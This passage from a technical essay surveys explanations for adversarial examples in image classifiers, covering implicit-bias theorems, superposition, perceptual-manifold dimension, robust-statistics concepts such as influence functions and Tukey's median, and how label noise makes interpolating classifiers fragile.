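But in the second network, all the other units are on the point of switching on. An attacker who starts at a positive point can add 4/d times the sum of all the negative points. Each of the d/2 negative units then outputs 4/d, which lowers the score by 2 in total, from 1 to −1. This change has length 2√2, or about 2.8, for any d. With 784 dimensions, the first network withstands any change shorter than 14.

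The general theorem covers m training points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another, with a substantial fraction carrying each label. If m isn't too large, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has an adversarial example within a distance of order √(d/m) of every training point. For the same points, there is a robust network that can be fooled only by perturbations of order √d.

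The same perturbation works for all the points, up to its sign. It is a multiple of

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ.

The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit's weights at a candidate solution are a combination of the training points. Moving a positive example against this sum therefore lowers the input to every positive hidden unit and raises the input to every negative one. The first part of the move brings any inactive negative units to the point of switching on. After that, every further step lowers the score until its sign flips.

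The theorem's result doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights, as long as training reaches a small enough loss. Vardi and colleagues checked this on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units needed perturbations of almost the same size. The effect also held with many more points than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the points were on the margin, and one small perturbation flipped the predicted labels of all of those.

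Photographs aren't close to orthogonal, and the experiments ran until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary training. The theorem also concerns only the training points, whereas an attacker usually cares about new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new inputs. Its data come in k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster has one label, and each input is a centre plus normal noise. With somewhat more than k training examples, enough to include every cluster, a trained two-layer network classifies new inputs almost perfectly. But a change of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify them, while a robust network can withstand changes of order √d.

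The intuition comes from a linear rule that adds up the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, and classifies an input by its dot product with the sum. This works on ordinary inputs, but the rule is sensitive to movement along all the centres at once, while a robust network responds, near a given input, only to the centre of that input's cluster. With 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the linear rule's boundary is 20 away from each centre. The centres are 141 apart, so a boundary midway between two of them would be about 71 from each. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are sensitive to all the clusters in much the same way.

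In this model, the data alone don't explain the fragility. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust. A different learning rule would therefore produce a robust classifier from the same examples that produce a fragile network.

Yet the direction that fools the network is also a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The sign of an input's dot product with the sum of labelled centres gives the right label for almost every ordinary input, and a small perturbation reverses that sign. Suppose we perturb every input just far enough to reverse the sign and then swap the label. A classifier that uses only this feature classifies both the relabelled and the ordinary inputs correctly, so the relabelling experiment could succeed here as well. The data contain a fragile pattern and several robust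 ones, and gradient descent learns the fragile one. This is probably the best way to combine the two explanations, at least for data of this kind.

### A different activation

If the bias of the training method is at fault, changing the network should change the outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tried this on nearly the same clustered data, scaled so that the K centres have length 1. They replaced the ReLU output of each hidden unit by its p-th power, divided by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by

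cosᵖ⁻¹(angle between the input and the unit's weights).

A unit that points in the same direction as the input keeps its full output, and one that points elsewhere loses most of it. If 50 of the centres are positive, a unit that points in their average direction has a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each of them. With p = 3, its output is 2% of what an ordinary ReLU would give, so the network benefits when hidden units line up with individual centres.

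Min and Vidal compared two classifiers that they built by hand. The first has units along the average direction of each class, which is what they expect ReLU training to find. When there is little noise, a change slightly longer than 1/√K fools it, where K is the number of clusters. With 100 clusters, that is about 0.1. The second classifier has a unit for each cluster centre and uses p of at least 2. It withstands nearly any change shorter than √2/2, or about 0.71. No classifier could do better, because this is half the distance between two centres.

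The theorem covers these two constructed classifiers. Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient descent reaches the first with ReLU and the second with p of 3 or slightly more, and they support this with partial theory and experiments. They also report that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. This gives some support to the view that training matters, though shallow networks are much simpler than modern photograph classifiers.

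The ReLU classifier's weakness resembles the feature compression that Gao and colleagues described, because the network uses only a small part of the difference between two clusters.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Training can also leave a network fragile by failing to change some of its weights. Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, for example because the last hundred pixels are always black. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values in any direction where every input is zero. This has no effect on ordinary inputs, because they are zero in those directions too. But if an attacker brightens the black pixels, the output depends partly on the random weights, and random networks have adversarial examples close to their inputs.

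*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, studies networks trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Fitting the data doesn't change the random starting weights in directions perpendicular to that subspace, so the network can remain sensitive to perturbations in those directions. This suggests two simple remedies. Smaller starting weights leave less randomness after training, and a penalty on large weights shrinks the components that fitting the data doesn't maintain.

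The mechanism also differs from the implicit bias above. In the limit that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir analysed, the weights are combinations of training points, so their component outside the subspace vanishes relative to their size. Leftover randomness matters only when training stops before the learned part of the weights has outgrown it, and training normally does stop that early. A network could suffer from both problems.

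Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's surfaces are a curved version of the same idea. Researchers often call such accounts off-manifold explanations, because the attack moves the input off the surface (or manifold) on which the data lie. Tanay and Griffin proposed another in 2016, in which the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little.

Real images vary at least slightly in almost every direction, and small variation can be informative. For example, one feature might have mean y and standard deviation 1, and a second might have mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05, where y is the label, ±1. The first feature alone gives 84% accuracy, with a typical input at distance 1 from the boundary. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Accuracy rises to 98.7%, but the typical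 distance drops to 0.125. The boundary has tilted, as Tanay and Griffin describe, but here the tilt comes from using an informative feature.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of data in general. In their model, vulnerability arises because the attacker's budget is the same in every direction, while the best classifier measures distance in each direction relative to how much the data vary in it. They take the relabelling experiment as evidence against the view that tilting is a form of overfitting, because a new network couldn't have learned anything about ordinary photographs from perturbations along meaningless directions. A 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, so leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation.

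### Features that share the same units

Two recent accounts start from what a network has learned to represent. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more features along directions that overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, causes features to interfere with one another.

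Suppose the direction for "whiskers" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If an attacker raises each of those 50 by 0.1, the layer registers an increase of

50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5

in whiskers, though nobody touched the whiskers. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses the small overlaps. It has no such protection against 50 of them arranged to agree. Gorton and Lewis add that the false signals pass to the next layer, where they can set off more interference. This brings back the stacking argument, with a specific kind of error for the layers to pass on.

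Their main experiments use a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. They trained 30 copies on data of different densities, from every feature always present to each present 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and with more superposition, an attack 10% as large as the average input length did more damage. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training, which made the toy networks more robust, reduced superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one.

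Gorton and Lewis could run only half of this test on ResNet18, a real photograph classifier, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared versions adversarially trained with different budgets. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. It might also mean that adversarial training simplifies a network's activity in some other way, though Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of one.

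In another test, images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images in the network's last stage, and 1.1 to 1.4 times as many in the earlier stages. Images altered by a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many in the last stage. If interference were the whole mechanism, the one-step attack should also have produced a clearer increase, unless it mostly failed to fool the network.

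The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause fragility. But changing the density of the data changes the task as well as how the network stores features. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in task should, if anything, hide the effect. The toy network also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, so "vulnerable" means a larger reconstruction error and involves no decision boundary.

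### How many images does a network call a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently puts in that class, here with a probability above 90%. They claim that this set has vastly more dimensions than the set of images people would put in the class. Since volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, the network would then accept exponentially many images that people would reject, and every photograph would have some of them nearby.

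To sample the set for "cat", they started from images of pure noise and changed each one step by step until the network was more than 90% sure it saw a cat. They then computed the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of these samples along their principal directions and combined them into the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. It was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similar figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

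Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. In the few classes where such networks came closest to the figure for photographs, some samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. In nearly all other cases, the samples looked like noise.

The correlation is clear, but it's less certain that high dimension explains the fragility. Strictly speaking, a continuous network's confident set has as many dimensions as the input space, whether or not the network is robust, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how the samples spread out, which depends on where they started. Pure noise varies equally in all directions. If a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a "cat", the samples will still be almost pure noise and the ratio will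 be close to its maximum. If the network is robust, the samples must change more and pick up a common structure, so the ratio will fall. The measured dimension may therefore partly be another measure of fragility.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a toy calculation to support a causal link. They replace the confident set with an ellipsoid at a random place in the 3,072-dimensional cube and compute its distance from a random point. As the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072, the squared distance drops from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, whereas an attack with the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 has an l2 size of at most 1.7. In this model, high dimension brings the set closer, but not as close as adversarial examples are.

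### Which explanation predicts transfer?

Every account here predicts that adversarial examples exist, so their existence can't tell the accounts apart. Other observations can:

| Explanation | Do attacks transfer to other networks? | Can a new network learn from relabelled attacks? | Does adding hidden units help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, if both networks learn the same features | Yes | No clear prediction |
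| Implicit bias, unrelated points | Yes, if both networks trained on the same examples | No, if the labels are random | No |
| Implicit bias, clusters | Yes, even from separate training samples | Yes, in principle | No |
| Random weights left in unused directions | No, if the starting weights differ | No | No clear prediction |
| Superposition | Only if both networks store features in similar ways | Yes | Yes, if the features stay the same |
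| Exponential misalignment | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The non-robust feature account most directly explains why attacks transfer between networks. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, every accurate classifier uses the weak features, so the same shift in those features fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested a related prediction with five network designs. If attacks transfer because networks share fragile features, then designs that learn more from one network's relabelled attacks should also be easier to fool with that network's attacks. They found this pattern, but five designs is a small sample.

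Implicit bias gives a different reason why attacks transfer between networks. In both theorems, the perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on any two-layer network that training might reach. For unrelated points with random labels, however, the perturbation depends on the training examples, and a second sample would give an unrelated direction, whereas for clusters it depends only on the centres and their labels, which all samples share. When Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacks did transfer between them, but only weakly until the researchers enlarged the distortions. So the networks' vulnerable directions come partly from the task and partly, it seems, from something that differs between networks or samples.

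Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing from them, as would be expected if they came from remnants of the random starting weights. One could test for such remnants by restricting an attack to the directions in which the training images vary least and then repeating the relabelling experiment. If a new network still learned to classify ordinary photographs, those directions would contain real information about the classes. If it learned nothing and the attacks failed to transfer, the perturbations would more likely come from the starting weights.

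One way to test whether superposition causes the fragility is to widen the network. A wider layer can store the same features with less overlap, so the network should become more robust, provided it doesn't use the extra room to learn more features. The implicit-bias theorems predict no change. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on at most 1,000 random points with random labels. These networks had more than enough units to give every point its own, yet they were as fragile as narrow ones. Superposition is therefore unlikely to be the cause in that setting, but such data contain no sparse features to store, and nobody has run an equally clean test on photographs.

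Exponential misalignment has yet to be tested with an experiment that lowers the dimension of a network's confident sets without training on perturbed images, and then measures robust accuracy. It would also help to estimate the dimension from samples that start as photographs, since the current estimates use samples that start as noise. Salvatore and colleagues have started from photographs only to measure distances, which correlated strongly with the distances measured from noise.

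## Is an adversarial example the same thing as an outlier?

The stacking argument is that networks are sensitive to small changes in their inputs because regressions are sensitive to outliers. But an adversarial example may not be an outlier, because it is defined by fooling a particular model, whereas an outlier stands out from the rest of the data regardless of the model fitted.

### Two derivatives

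Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. Let T(F) be the estimate that data with distribution F would give, and mix in a tiny share t of data at a single point z. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate, divided by t, as t shrinks to zero:

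IF(z) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t.

Here Δ_z is the distribution that always gives the value z. For the mean μ, the new estimate is (1 − t)μ + tz, so the influence function is z − μ, which has no upper limit. If we add the data point 500 to the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then t = 1/6 and the mean rises by 497/6, or about 83.

Least squares estimates a list of coefficients θ and predicts θ·x for an input x. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, splits the influence of a training point (x₀, y₀) on a regression into two factors. For least squares they are

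IF(x₀, y₀) = (y₀ − θ·x₀) × Σ⁻¹x₀,

where Σ is the table of average products of the inputs. The first factor is the point's residual, or distance from the fitted prediction, and the second depends on the position of its inputs. Neither has a limit. Huber's loss limits the first factor but not the second, so a training point with extreme inputs can still have unlimited influence unless the method also gives such points less weight.

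The input gradient of the same regression is θ, the derivative of a prediction with respect to x with the coefficients held fixed.

Suppose a regression has one input, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a slope of 2. A training point at x₀ = 10, y₀ = 0 has a residual of −20 and an influence of −200. If such points make up 0.1% of the data, they lower the slope by about 0.2. Changing a new input by 0.1 changes the prediction for that input by 0.2 and leaves the slope at 2.

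Both derivatives describe only small changes. Loh's notes reproduce a rule of thumb that the influence function is quite accurate for contamination up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For example, the median of normal data with variance 1 has an influence function of at most 1.25. With 12.5% contamination, it predicts a shift of up to 0.157, and the true worst case is 0.180. With 25%, it predicts up to 0.31, and the true worst case is 0.43.

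### Neither kind of robustness implies the other

Take a regression with 100 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let every true coefficient be 0.1. Suppose an outlier-resistant method recovers these coefficients perfectly from badly contaminated data. An attacker who may change each input by 0.1 can still raise all of them at once and move the prediction by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0.

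The predictions have a standard deviation of 1 across cases. So the attacker moves the prediction by one standard deviation while moving each input by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The reverse case is the earlier model that always predicts the mean of its training values. Changing its input can't change its prediction, but its breakdown point is only 1/n. A model that predicts the median instead resists both input perturbations and outliers in the training data, while the regression resists neither if we fit its 100 coefficients by least squares.

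Outlier-resistant regression is designed to recover the coefficients that clean data would have given, so it doesn't reduce the input gradient. If those coefficients make predictions sensitive to small changes in the inputs, a perfect robust fit will be just as sensitive. Reducing that sensitivity requires different coefficients, such as those sought by training on worst-case inputs.

The attacked input in this example wouldn't look like an outlier either. A vector of 100 standard normal values has a Euclidean length of about 10, give or take 0.7, and the attack typically changes that length by about 0.1. If the outcomes contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attack shifts the residual by one standard deviation, which is too small a shift to stand out. A statistician who checked both the position and the residual probably wouldn't flag the point.

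This depends on the inputs varying equally in all directions. If the data have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, a shift of 0.1 along it is ten standard deviations, and a test that accounts for the spread of the data would flag it. So an adversarial example can be a statistical outlier even when it looks normal to a person, but it doesn't have to be one.

### Small shifts of the training data

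Statisticians have also studied data in which the observations move only slightly. Hampel distinguished two measures of sensitivity in his 1973 survey. Gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function, which limits the harm that a small share of bad data can do. Local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope of the influence function, or

the largest value of |IF(z′) − IF(z)| / |z′ − z|.

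Hampel's local-shift sensitivity measures the effect of what he called "wiggling" the data, such as by rounding. It has the same form as a Lipschitz constant, so it is the classical measure most similar to those people compute for networks.

The mean's influence function is a straight line with slope 1, so it has no maximum but is never steep. The median's is flat on both sides and jumps at the median itself, from −1.25 to 1.25 for normal data with variance 1. Huber's estimator, which counts errors beyond a threshold only in proportion to their size, avoids both extremes. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, its values for normal data are as follows:

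| Estimate | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Infinite | 1 |
| Median | 1.25 | Infinite |
| Huber's estimator, threshold 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.15 |

One of Hampel's examples shows both effects. In a 1905 experiment, ten patients tried two sleeping drugs, which differed in extra hours of sleep by 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. The mean difference is 1.58 and the median is 1.3. Misplacing a decimal point and writing 46 for 4.6 raises the mean to 5.72 and doesn't change the median. Rounding every original value to the nearest hour lowers the mean by only 0.08, to 1.5, but lowers the median by 0.3, to 1.

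The median has infinite local-shift sensitivity, but it never moves further than the largest shift of any observation. In a sample of 1,001 values, moving the middle one slightly moves the median by the same amount, which is 1,001 times as far as it moves the mean. This ratio grows without limit as the sample grows. Hampel considered rounding usually the least harmful flaw in data, and he ranked a limit on local-shift sensitivity second in importance to a limit on gross-error sensitivity.

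That ranking makes sense when estimating a single number, because small shifts in the data can't change a mean or a median much. It doesn't carry over to a function with thousands of inputs, where small shifts in many inputs can add up within one prediction. Local-shift sensitivity also concerns the observations used to fit a model, whereas an adversarial example is given to a model that has already been fitted.

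In regression, however, the two derivatives are related. If we shift the inputs of one training point by δ and leave its outcome alone, its residual changes by −θ·δ. The same shift in a new input changes its prediction by θ·δ. A large input gradient therefore also makes a regression sensitive to small errors in its training inputs, although the effect of each training point shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect on a new prediction does not.

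### Few large changes and many small ones

Hampel (1971) wanted a definition of robustness that covered both gross errors and rounding, so *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* based it on the Prokhorov distance between distributions. Two distributions are within a distance ε of each other if we can pair their values so that at most a share ε of the pairs are more than ε apart. A distance of 0.01 therefore allows 1% of the data to move anywhere and the other 99% to move by up to 0.01.

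Roughly, an estimate is qualitatively robust if a small enough Prokhorov change in the data distribution changes the estimate's behavior only slightly, at every sample size. The mean is not qualitatively robust, because moving 1% of the data far enough moves it any distance. The median is qualitatively robust for standard normal data, even though its local-shift sensitivity is infinite. A Prokhorov change of 0.01 moves it by at most about 0.035.

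Qualitative robustness is a form of continuity, which isn't enough to rule out adversarial examples. An ordinary network's scores are also continuous, so for any image that isn't exactly on the decision boundary, a small enough change doesn't change the predicted class. But "small enough" can mean too small for a person to see, and qualitative robustness doesn't specify how large a change the network must tolerate.

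In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) use a different distance to measure each of the two kinds of corruption. Total-variation distance is the share of the data that an adversary has to replace to turn one distribution into the other, however far the replacements lie from the originals. Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that the data have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

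Suppose an attacker changes every value in every CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step. If none of the altered images matches an original, the total-variation distance between the original and altered datasets is 1, the largest possible. The Wasserstein distance in the l2 norm is at most √3072/255, or about 0.22, which is tiny for images of this size. In a neighbourhood built for outliers, this invisible change therefore counts as replacing all the data.

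But a Wasserstein-1 budget limits only the average movement. With the same 0.22, the attacker could leave 99% of the images unchanged and move the rest by about 22 each, which is enough to turn a photograph into an unrelated one. The perturbation budget for an adversarial example is stricter because it limits how far each input can move.

How hard a quantity is to estimate also depends on which of the two distances limits the adversary. An adversary who can replace even a small share of the data can shift the mean by any amount, but one with a Wasserstein-1 budget can shift it by no more than that budget. Zhu and colleagues therefore call mean estimation trivial in the Wasserstein case. The average square, which least squares depends on, is harder to estimate because moving one observation in 10,000 by 1,000 shifts the data by only 0.1 on average but can raise the average square by about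 100.

To rule out such cases, Zhu and colleagues assume that the true distribution is resilient. For estimating a mean, this means that deleting any small share of the distribution hardly changes its mean. Deleting the top 5% of a standard normal distribution lowers its mean by 0.11, and no other deletion of 5% moves it further. If two distributions differ by 5% in total variation, we can delete 5% from each and be left with the same distribution. So if both are as resilient as the standard normal, their means are at most 0.22 apart.

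This gives a way to estimate the mean. If an adversary corrupts 2.5% of the data, the statistician can look for a resilient distribution that differs from the corrupted one by at most 2.5%. The true distribution also differs from the corrupted one by at most 2.5%, so it differs from the chosen one by at most 5%, and the error in the mean is at most 0.22 when there is plenty of data. The argument requires most of the data to be untouched, so it gives no protection if the attacker has changed every observation slightly.

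### Who moves first

Blanchet and colleagues put the difference between optimistic and pessimistic defences in terms of two games. Nature moves first when the data are contaminated, and the statistician moves first when the damage comes after deployment. If Q stands for a distribution near the observed data, the two strategies are

optimistic: choose θ to minimise the smallest average loss over all allowed Q,

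pessimistic: choose θ to minimise the largest average loss over all allowed Q.

The optimistic strategy can produce a classical robust estimate. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie in which the statistician estimates the centre θ of a sample by least squares and may also choose a weight ωᵢ for each value. The weights have to satisfy Σ 1/ωᵢ = n², as equal weights of 1/n do. If dᵢ is the distance from θ to the i-th value, the most favourable weights are proportional to 1/dᵢ, and the weighted sum of squares becomes

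(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)² / n².

Minimising this is the same as minimising the sum of the distances, which the median does. For the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 500, the median is 3, and the value 500 gets 1/497 of the weight of the value 4.

Suppose an adversary chooses the weights to make the loss as large as possible, and may give each value up to twice its usual share. The adversary then puts the most weight on the values furthest from whatever centre the statistician picks. A pessimistic statistician, who minimises this worst-case loss, picks 200.8, where the adversary gives 500 and 1 a weight of 0.4 each and gives 2 the remaining 0.2. This is closer to 500 than the ordinary mean of 102 is, whereas the optimist almost ignores 500.

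If 500 is a typing error, 3 is a sensible estimate, but if 500 is real and might turn up more often, a model that ignores it will fail badly. An adversarial example is closer to the second case, because the classifier has to give an answer for it unless the system can refuse to answer.

The order of moves distinguishes the two problems less sharply than it first appears to. In the standard guarantees for robust estimators, which Blanchet and colleagues also describe, the statistician chooses a method before facing the worst contamination. A classifier, like an estimator, computes its answer after the attack. They differ more clearly in the data they receive. The estimator receives a whole sample, most of it intact, and can compare the bad values with the good ones. The classifier receives a single input, and under the usual perturbation budgets the attacker may have changed every pixel of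 it.

An attack that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, is much more like contamination, with the pixels as the sample. Some researchers have built robust estimators into networks for related reasons.

### Many dimensions make both problems worse

When each data point is a long list of numbers, outliers can also do harm through many small effects that add up. The obvious way to extend the median to such data is to take the median of each coordinate separately. *Robustness in train and test time* (Vepakomma) describes an attack on this estimate. The good data are normal with variance 1 in every coordinate, and the adversary places a share η of the points far above the true mean in every coordinate. This shifts each coordinate's median by an amount proportional to η, so the whole estimate shifts by an amount roughly proportional to η√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

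With η = 10%, each median shifts by 0.14, a seventh of a standard deviation. In 784 dimensions, as in an MNIST image, the total error is 0.14 × √784, or 3.9. Each coordinate is only slightly off, but the errors all have the same sign. The arithmetic is the same in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a weighted sum, where many small changes all push the sum in one direction.

Tukey's median offers a solution for contaminated data. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data found on either side of any flat boundary through it.

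In the example, any boundary through the true mean has at least half of the good points on each side, so the true mean's depth is at least 45%. The coordinatewise median lies 3.9 from the true mean along the diagonal. A boundary through it at right angles to the diagonal has almost no points on its outer side except the 10% that the adversary placed there. The median's depth is therefore about 10%, so it can't be the deepest point.

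The same comparison limits how far Tukey's median can be from the truth. At distance r, the outer side of the boundary contains at most 0.9 × Φ(−r) + 0.1 of the data, where Φ(−r) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below −r. This share falls below 45% once r exceeds 0.28. So with unlimited data, 10% contamination moves Tukey's median by at most 0.28, whether there are two dimensions or 784. With n observations, Loh gives an error of order η + √(d/n), so the dimension d still affects the sampling error but no longer multiplies the contamination η.

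Loh gives a computing time for Tukey's median that grows as n^(d−1), which is far too long for images. Practical methods instead look for the extra variance that outliers cause. For 10% of the points to shift the mean by 1 in some direction, they have to lie about 10 away from the good points on average in that direction. This adds about 9 to a variance that should be 1. Filtering methods find the direction with the largest variance, reduce the weight of the points furthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has much excess variance.

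None of this helps against an adversary who moves every observation a little. If someone adds 0.14 to every coordinate of every training point, the data look exactly like clean data with a different mean. In 784 dimensions, the mean is again off by 3.9, and no estimator can detect the shift because every observation has moved. An estimator can therefore avoid the factor √d when the adversary corrupts a small share of the points, but not when the adversary can shift every point and the budget limits each coordinate separately.

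### Are deep networks robust in the traditional sense?

In *Are Deep Neural Networks "Robust"?*, Meer (2020) argues that they are not. In computer vision, his field, robust estimation usually means separating good data, or inliers, from outliers. He counts 31,200 search results that combine the word "robust" with deep networks in computer vision, and he objects to this use. He argues that a network doesn't separate inliers from outliers, that its outputs come from long training rather than being estimated directly from the input, and that a small adversarial perturbation can make it wrong.

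His standard of comparison is RANSAC, a 1981 method for finding a structure such as a line among scattered points. To find a line, RANSAC picks two points at random, the fewest that define one, and counts how many of the other points lie within a chosen distance of the line through them. After many tries, it keeps the line with the most points nearby and refits it to those points. Meer traces the idea back to Roger Boscovich, who worked out the shape of the Earth from five measurements in 1755. Boscovich calculated a solution from each of the ten possible pairs, threw out two that looked too different, and averaged the other eight.

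Meer is right that the two fields mean different things by "robust", and that success in one sense doesn't establish success in the other. But much of his conclusion follows from his definition. RANSAC takes a set of points and returns a line, whereas a trained image classifier takes one image and returns a label, so it has no sample of images to divide into inliers and outliers. The line that RANSAC returns can also be sensitive to small changes in its input. If the line is steep, a small change in x causes a large change in y, however well RANSAC removed the outliers. So the fact that networks don't separate inliers from outliers doesn't explain why they have adversarial examples.

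The definition is also narrower than the one many statisticians use. The median and Huber's estimator limit the influence of outliers without discarding any data. Loh warns against cleaning the data before fitting, because several outliers can hide one another and a robust fit may be needed to recognise them. Hampel reports simulations in which strict rejection rules worked about as well as the best alternatives when the bad values were far away, but much worse than many other robust estimators when good and bad values were hard to tell apart.

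Strict rejection can even make an estimate sensitive to small changes. If a point lies just inside RANSAC's distance limit, a tiny shift can remove it from the final fit, so the estimate jumps. Such a rule has infinite local-shift sensitivity, as Hampel defined it. Meer lists other causes of RANSAC failure, such as too many outliers or a badly chosen distance limit, and prefers MISRE, a newer method that estimates the scale of the inliers from the data.

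He also criticizes networks for failing on inputs unlike their training data and for needing retraining when someone adds a new category. These are real weaknesses, but they are different from vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are almost identical to inputs that the network gets right. The need for retraining is also not unique to networks, since a program that fits lines needs a new formula before it can find circles.

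A fairer comparison is between RANSAC and the training of a network, because both fit a model to data that may contain bad points. Adversarial examples for the finished network are weak evidence of how robust its training is to those points.

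## Do bad training points make a network fragile at test time?

A bad training point can create adversarial examples at test time. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat" in the training set, and the network is trained until it fits every label. The network then classifies that photograph as a cat, so the photograph is an adversarial example for any dog picture within the perturbation budget of it.

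### Counting the damage in two dimensions

Suppose n training points are placed at random in a unit square. The true label is "blue" everywhere, but each training label is changed to "red" with probability η. A classifier that interpolates must predict "red" at every red point, but the red regions can be arbitrarily small, so its ordinary error can be close to zero.

An attacker with an l2 budget of ε can still reach a red point from anywhere within ε of it. Each red point therefore endangers a disc of area πε². There are about ηn red points, so if we ignore the edges of the square, the endangered share is about

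1 − e^(−ηnπε²).

With 1% of the labels wrong and a budget of 0.05, the share grows quickly:

| Training points | Red points | Share of the square in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.96% |

If each red region in the last row has a radius of 0.001, the classifier is wrong on only 0.3% of ordinary inputs, yet almost every input has an adversarial example.

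The noise rate and the sample size matter only through their product, the number of wrong labels. Collecting more data of the same quality therefore makes an interpolating classifier easier to fool. In contrast, more data with the same share of contamination does no extra harm to an estimate of a mean or a median.

### How far the theorems reach

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a version of this for any classifier that fits its training data exactly. In the simplest case, the inputs fall into k balls of radius ε/2, each with the same probability and each containing only one class. The chance that a given ball receives no mislabelled training point is at most e^(−ηn/k). So if

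n ≥ (k/η) log(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabelled point. Two points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so every input has an adversarial example. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and δ = 5%, about 76,000 training points are enough. The full theorem also covers balls of unequal probability that contain only part of the data.

It isn't clear that real images fall into single-class balls like these. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that condition. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If labels flip independently with probability η and

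n ≥ (8N / μη) log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier can be fooled on at least a share μ/4 of the inputs.

The law assumes very little about the data, but N can be enormous. For images with 784 pixels and an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the balls are cubes with sides of 0.2, and covering the whole space of images takes 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, of them. Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is 10⁷⁸⁴. Yet wrong labels already make networks more fragile when they are trained on MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images.

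Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so the relevant dimension could be much lower. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether a lower dimension would make the law fit earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. To reach the same adversarial error in those experiments, an attacker needed a perturbation budget four times as large against a network trained with 10% wrong labels as against one trained with 70%. If the law explained this in k dimensions, 4ᵏ would have to be about 7, so k would be about 1.4, which is surely too low for photographs.

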